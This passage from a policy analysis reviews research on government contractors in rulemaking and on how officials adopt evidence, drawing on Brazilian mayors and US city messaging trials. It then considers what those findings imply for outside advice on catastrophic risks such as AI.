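The totals are probably too low, partly because a contracting officer gives each contract the code that fits most of the work. If a firm spends 70% of a $10 million contract on computer support and 30% on drafting rules, the database shows $10 million of computer support and no rulemaking. Agencies have also been combining small contracts into larger ones, which hides more of this work, and they can use vague headings such as program management. A smaller error makes the totals too high, because some cost-benefit studies have nothing to do with rules. Potter thinks her figures are "the tip of the iceberg". She is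 probably right, but nobody has measured the rest, so the true total could be twice or twenty times as large.

Spending is a poor guide to influence. A $200,000 analysis might determine the details of a rule that costs industry $100 million a year.

Potter's data show that an agency can rely heavily on one firm. Tetra Tech, an engineering consultancy, received $152 million for regulatory work over the period, 99% of it from the EPA. The EPA's payments to the firm made up about 40% of the agency's spending under the two codes. The public descriptions of these contracts mention only "technical and administrative support" for the office that deals with wastewater. Tetra Tech also advertises help for companies that must comply with the EPA's water rules. Potter did not find that the firm had worked on a rule and then advised companies about the same rule, but the public records are not detailed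 enough to exclude the possibility.

### Objections, staff shortages and disclosure

Dooling and Potter see little danger in clerical or specialist contracts. They worry about contractors who work like staff, because these people learn an agency's plans but don't have to disclose their finances as fully as officials do. Like DARPA's support contractors, these contractors also have a reason to agree with whoever renews their contract, while a civil servant can usually object and keep the job.

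That difference could cause legal trouble. Courts expect an agency to reason its way to a rule, but a firm eager to please may supply the reasons for a decision officials have already made. Dooling and Potter also warned that heavy use of contractors could weaken an agency's claim to "Chevron deference", the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, so only the concern about reasoning still applies.

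The democratic objection is that the public cannot easily see who wrote a rule. Contractors answer to the agency, not to voters, and freedom of information law does not bind companies the way it binds agencies.

Dooling and Potter also describe a "doom loop". An understaffed agency hires contractors and keeps issuing rules on time. Congress and the agency's leaders see steady output, so they see no reason to pay for more employees. After a few years the agency can no longer write rules without the contractors, and it has few employees left who can judge their work.

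Officials answer these concerns by saying that they often have nobody else to do the work. The EPA, the biggest spender in Potter's data, has been short of staff for years. An agency that needs a hydrologist for six months would waste money by hiring one permanently. The federal government lost roughly a tenth of its employees in 2025, which strengthens the officials' argument but also leaves fewer of them to check what contractors write.

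After receiving the study, ACUS adopted *Contractors in Rulemaking* in June 2022. It recommended that agencies publish policies on the use of contractors and guard against conflicts of interest. It also said that when a contractor does work closely associated with decisions the law reserves for officials, the agency should disclose the contractor's role in the published rule or its public file, and name the firm unless the law forbids it. ACUS suggested that the White House budget office consider issuing guidance with examples of what contractors may and may not do.

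These recommendations are not binding, and there is no public count of the agencies that have followed them. Under the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies must ensure that documents disclose a contractor's part in them, much as they had to under the older version. This general duty falls short of the notice that ACUS wanted in each rule. Dooling and Potter had also suggested reserving the drafting of rules for officials, as the budget office had already done for agencies' legislative proposals. The rewritten regulation instead dropped legislative proposals from its list of work reserved for officials.

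### Briefing mayors in Brazil

Dooling and Potter's research shows what outsiders do, but not whether an official would have decided differently without them. An experiment can test this by giving information to randomly chosen officials and comparing their decisions with those of the rest.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*. Brazilian mayors suit this kind of research because there are more than 5,500 of them and each has real power over local policy.

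The larger experiment took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The session drew 37.9% of those invited. A Brazilian instructor presented the results of several trials, including one in Peru where simple reminders had raised payment by 10%, and gave each mayor a short summary to take home. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached somebody in 81% of them.

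About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points. The effect of the invitation itself was smaller, because most invited mayors stayed away:

*effect of inviting a mayor ≈ share who attend × effect of attending = 0.379 × 10.3 ≈ 4 percentage points*

Of every 100 mayors invited, about 32 would have used reminders anyway, 38 attended the session, and about four changed their policy because of it. An adviser who counted only the meetings would see about one success in ten, rather than one in 25 invitations.

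The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from about zero to 21 points, which is twice the estimate. Tax officials gave much the same answers as the mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the research findings persuaded the mayors, or whether a plain recommendation from the same trusted hosts would have worked as well.

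In their other experiment, the researchers measured beliefs by asking 764 local officials, mostly mayors, to guess how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They then showed many of the officials the result of a real study. On average, these officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. An official who expected a gain of 10 points and then read about a gain of 40 would typically have ended up near 20. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found no sign that officials paid more attention to results that confirmed what they already believed.

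The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, but by less than was statistically justified. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so under a simple model of rational learning, officials should have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. They gave it less than twice as much. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the officials trusted the small study too much or the large one too little.

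There are hardly any large studies to inform advice on catastrophic risk. If officials in Washington read evidence as these mayors did, they would give far too much weight to a survey of five to ten AI researchers.

### Which tested changes American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied US cities that had tested an idea on their own residents, whereas the Brazilian mayors heard about research from other places. The cities had worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that helps governments test small changes to letters, emails and other messages. Its North American office ran 73 randomised trials with 30 cities between 2015 and 2019. In 21 trials the city changed a message it was already sending, such as a letter about unpaid traffic fines, and in the other 52 it introduced a new one. On average, the tested messages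 raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

These changes were easy to adopt because city staff had helped design them, lawyers had approved them and the new wording cost almost nothing. Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking every department involved what it was now sending, and they got an answer for all 73 trials. The cities had adopted the tested message in 20 of them, or 27%.

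| Comparison | Adoption rates |
|---|---|
| City already sent the message before the trial / message was new | 67% / 12% |
| Largest third of effects / smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| Original city contact still in the department / gone | 33% / 19% |
| Larger city / smaller city | 32% / 22% |
| Statistically clear benefit / no clear benefit | 30% / 25% |

Only the first difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Before seeing the results, 118 people, mainly academics and specialists in such trials, had predicted them for the researchers. Their average guess for the overall rate, 32%, was close, but they expected an existing message to make a difference of only 11 percentage points, far less than the actual 55.

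At these rates, if an adviser ran 100 trials that each introduced a new letter, about 12 cities would keep the letter. If the adviser instead found and improved 100 letters that cities were already sending, about 67 would keep the change. Trials with a clear benefit are followed by only about five more adoptions per 100 than trials with an unclear one.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone is responsible for sending it, and changing the wording takes little time. A new letter needs a person to send it, a schedule and a place in the budget, and after the trial nobody has been told to provide them. Cities that dropped a new message had usually stopped sending anything. The cost of paper and postage does not explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails. The quality of a city's government does not explain it either, since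 the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. But the researchers could not assign existing and new messages at random, so some hidden difference between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

Staff remembered a trial's result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they mentioned it, so they had not simply forgotten the evidence. For 25 trials in which a change had worked but the city had dropped it, the researchers asked the employees responsible what would have helped most. The employees pointed to leaders making the change a priority, and put stronger evidence among the least helpful things on the list.

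Evidence may have had more effect indirectly. In 22% of the trials, staff said the work had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or run their own experiments. They were more likely to say this after a clearly successful trial. The cities reported these effects themselves, so this evidence is less reliable than a letter the researchers could read.

### What a list of successes leaves out

The city trials show how misleading it is to study only the advice that officials took. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

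| | Adopted | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a clear benefit | 10 | 23 |
| Trials without one | 10 | 30 |

Half of the 20 adopted changes had strong evidence behind them, but so did 23 of the 53 dropped changes, or 43%. Strong evidence therefore made little difference to whether a change was adopted. Someone who looked only at the adopted changes would miss this and might conclude that good evidence persuades officials.

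This study is unusually complete, but it omits another 27 trials that the Behavioural Insights Team started with cities and abandoned because of practical or bureaucratic obstacles. If none of those led to a lasting change, the success rate for all 100 projects was 20% rather than 27%.

For advice on dangerous technologies there is no such list, and people learn about cases from the press, memoirs and advisers themselves. The success rate they see depends on how often each kind of outcome becomes public:

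*visible success rate = (a × s) ÷ [a × s + (1 − a) × f]*

Here *a* is the true share of advice that changes a decision, *s* is the chance that the public hears about a success, and *f* is the chance that it hears about a failure. If 5% of advice changes a decision, and the public hears about 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, then 46% of the cases it hears about will be successes, about nine times the true rate.

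Secrecy can also make outsiders look less successful than they are. Some think-tank advisers say their best work consists of private memos whose ideas an official later presents as the government's own. If the public hears about only 1% of successes and 5% of failures, the visible success rate falls to about 1%. Famous cases are therefore unreliable evidence of how often outsiders succeed. They are more useful for showing how a success or failure came about.

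### Studies of national governments

There is less research on national agencies. DellaVigna and colleagues summarise a study by Toma and Bell (2024), who asked 192 employees of 22 US federal agencies to judge the value of hypothetical programs in health, education and foreign aid. The employees did not have to adopt anything, so the study measured how officials interpret evidence rather than how they act on it. Mehmood and colleagues (2022) trained Pakistani deputy ministers in AI, which is closer to technology policy, but they also measured the officials' support for a policy rather than its adoption.

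Two other studies in the same summary followed real programs. Kremer and colleagues (2019) found that 24% of 41 innovations funded by the US Agency for International Development had reached more than a million people. Those that used an existing distribution network did better, much as existing letters did in the cities. Wang and Yang (2022) examined 633 policies that Chinese ministries tried out in particular regions and found that 54% later became national policy. Local politicians made special efforts to help the trials succeed, and the choice of regions also biased the results, so the higher Chinese rate does not show that Chinese officials follow evidence more closely.

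*Buying Evidence?* (Potter 2025), a study of how American presidents use contracts, found that new administrations are more likely to end research projects that began under their predecessors. A commissioned study may therefore stop because its sponsor lost an election, even if the work is good. Presidents can also influence what later officials know by choosing which questions the government pays to answer.

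Potter's *Going Private* (2027) comes closest to directly comparing contractors with permanent staff. She argues that contractors are easier for a president to control because the government can hire and fire them quickly. According to the publisher's description, presidents of both parties have used contractors to advance their priorities and get around civil servants who resisted. If she is right, some of what looks like contractors' influence is actually that of the political leaders who hired them, and a contractor may write an entire policy without affecting its direction.

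Potter draws on interviews, case studies and new data, but she could not assign work at random to contractors and officials. No published experiment appears to have done so. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could give officials the same memo and tell half of them that a contractor wrote it and the other half that a colleague did. But they would need about 340 decisions in each group to detect a rise in adoption from 27% to 37% with the reliability researchers normally want. No agency makes hundreds of comparable decisions about engineered viruses or advanced AI, so researchers would probably have to use imaginary ones.

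### From tax letters to catastrophic risk

None of these studies covers nuclear weapons, pathogens, cyber attacks or the safety of AI models. Some of their findings seem more likely than others to apply to those areas.

Inertia probably affects decisions in those fields too. Several outcomes resemble those in the cities, which preferred changing something they already did to starting something new. Federal guidance tightened the DNA screening that many companies already did, and NIH has drafted a standard form for accidents, most of which laboratories already have to report. Gryphon's national accident database and the independent review of AI models that a RAND researcher proposed in 2023 would both have been new, and officials adopted neither. These examples illustrate the idea but can't test it, because the outcomes were known before anyone looked for the pattern.

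Kennedy's nuclear locks are an exception, since they were new equipment that the armed services did not want. They had a leader who made the change a priority, which the city employees said was missing. Catastrophic risks can attract attention from leaders that a letter about parking fines would not, so adoption rates might be higher than the cities' 27% when a president or a congressional committee is worried. They might be much lower the rest of the time, because the city trials had already cleared the legal and political obstacles that stop most proposals about dangerous technology.

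The finding about evidence is harder to apply to catastrophic risk. City officials could use a randomised trial to see within months whether a new letter brought in more money, but nobody can run a trial to see whether a safeguard prevents a pandemic. Officials may read more carefully when millions of lives are at stake, or they may rely even more on their trust in the adviser because they can't check the answer.

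The research on rulemaking applies least well to secret work. A regulation leaves a public file, and Dooling and Potter could find and question the people who had worked on it. A classified program has no public comments or published rule, and the intelligence agencies withheld some of their sensitive contracts even from Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors. Contractors might have more influence in secret work because it requires clearances and special knowledge, which leaves fewer people able to check what they write, but no data show this.

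Both studies tracked effects for only a limited time, up to two years for Hjort and colleagues and up to six for DellaVigna and colleagues. Hjort's team noted that research can also have a slow effect, by changing how people think about a problem, and that their experiment could not detect this. Much of the outside work on catastrophic risk is meant to have that kind of effect.

Agencies could collect better evidence without running experiments. GAO already publishes whether agencies have carried out its recommendations. If an agency kept a similar list for every study it commissioned, including the ones nobody used, researchers could at least calculate a success rate. If the list were classified, an inspector general could still do the calculation.
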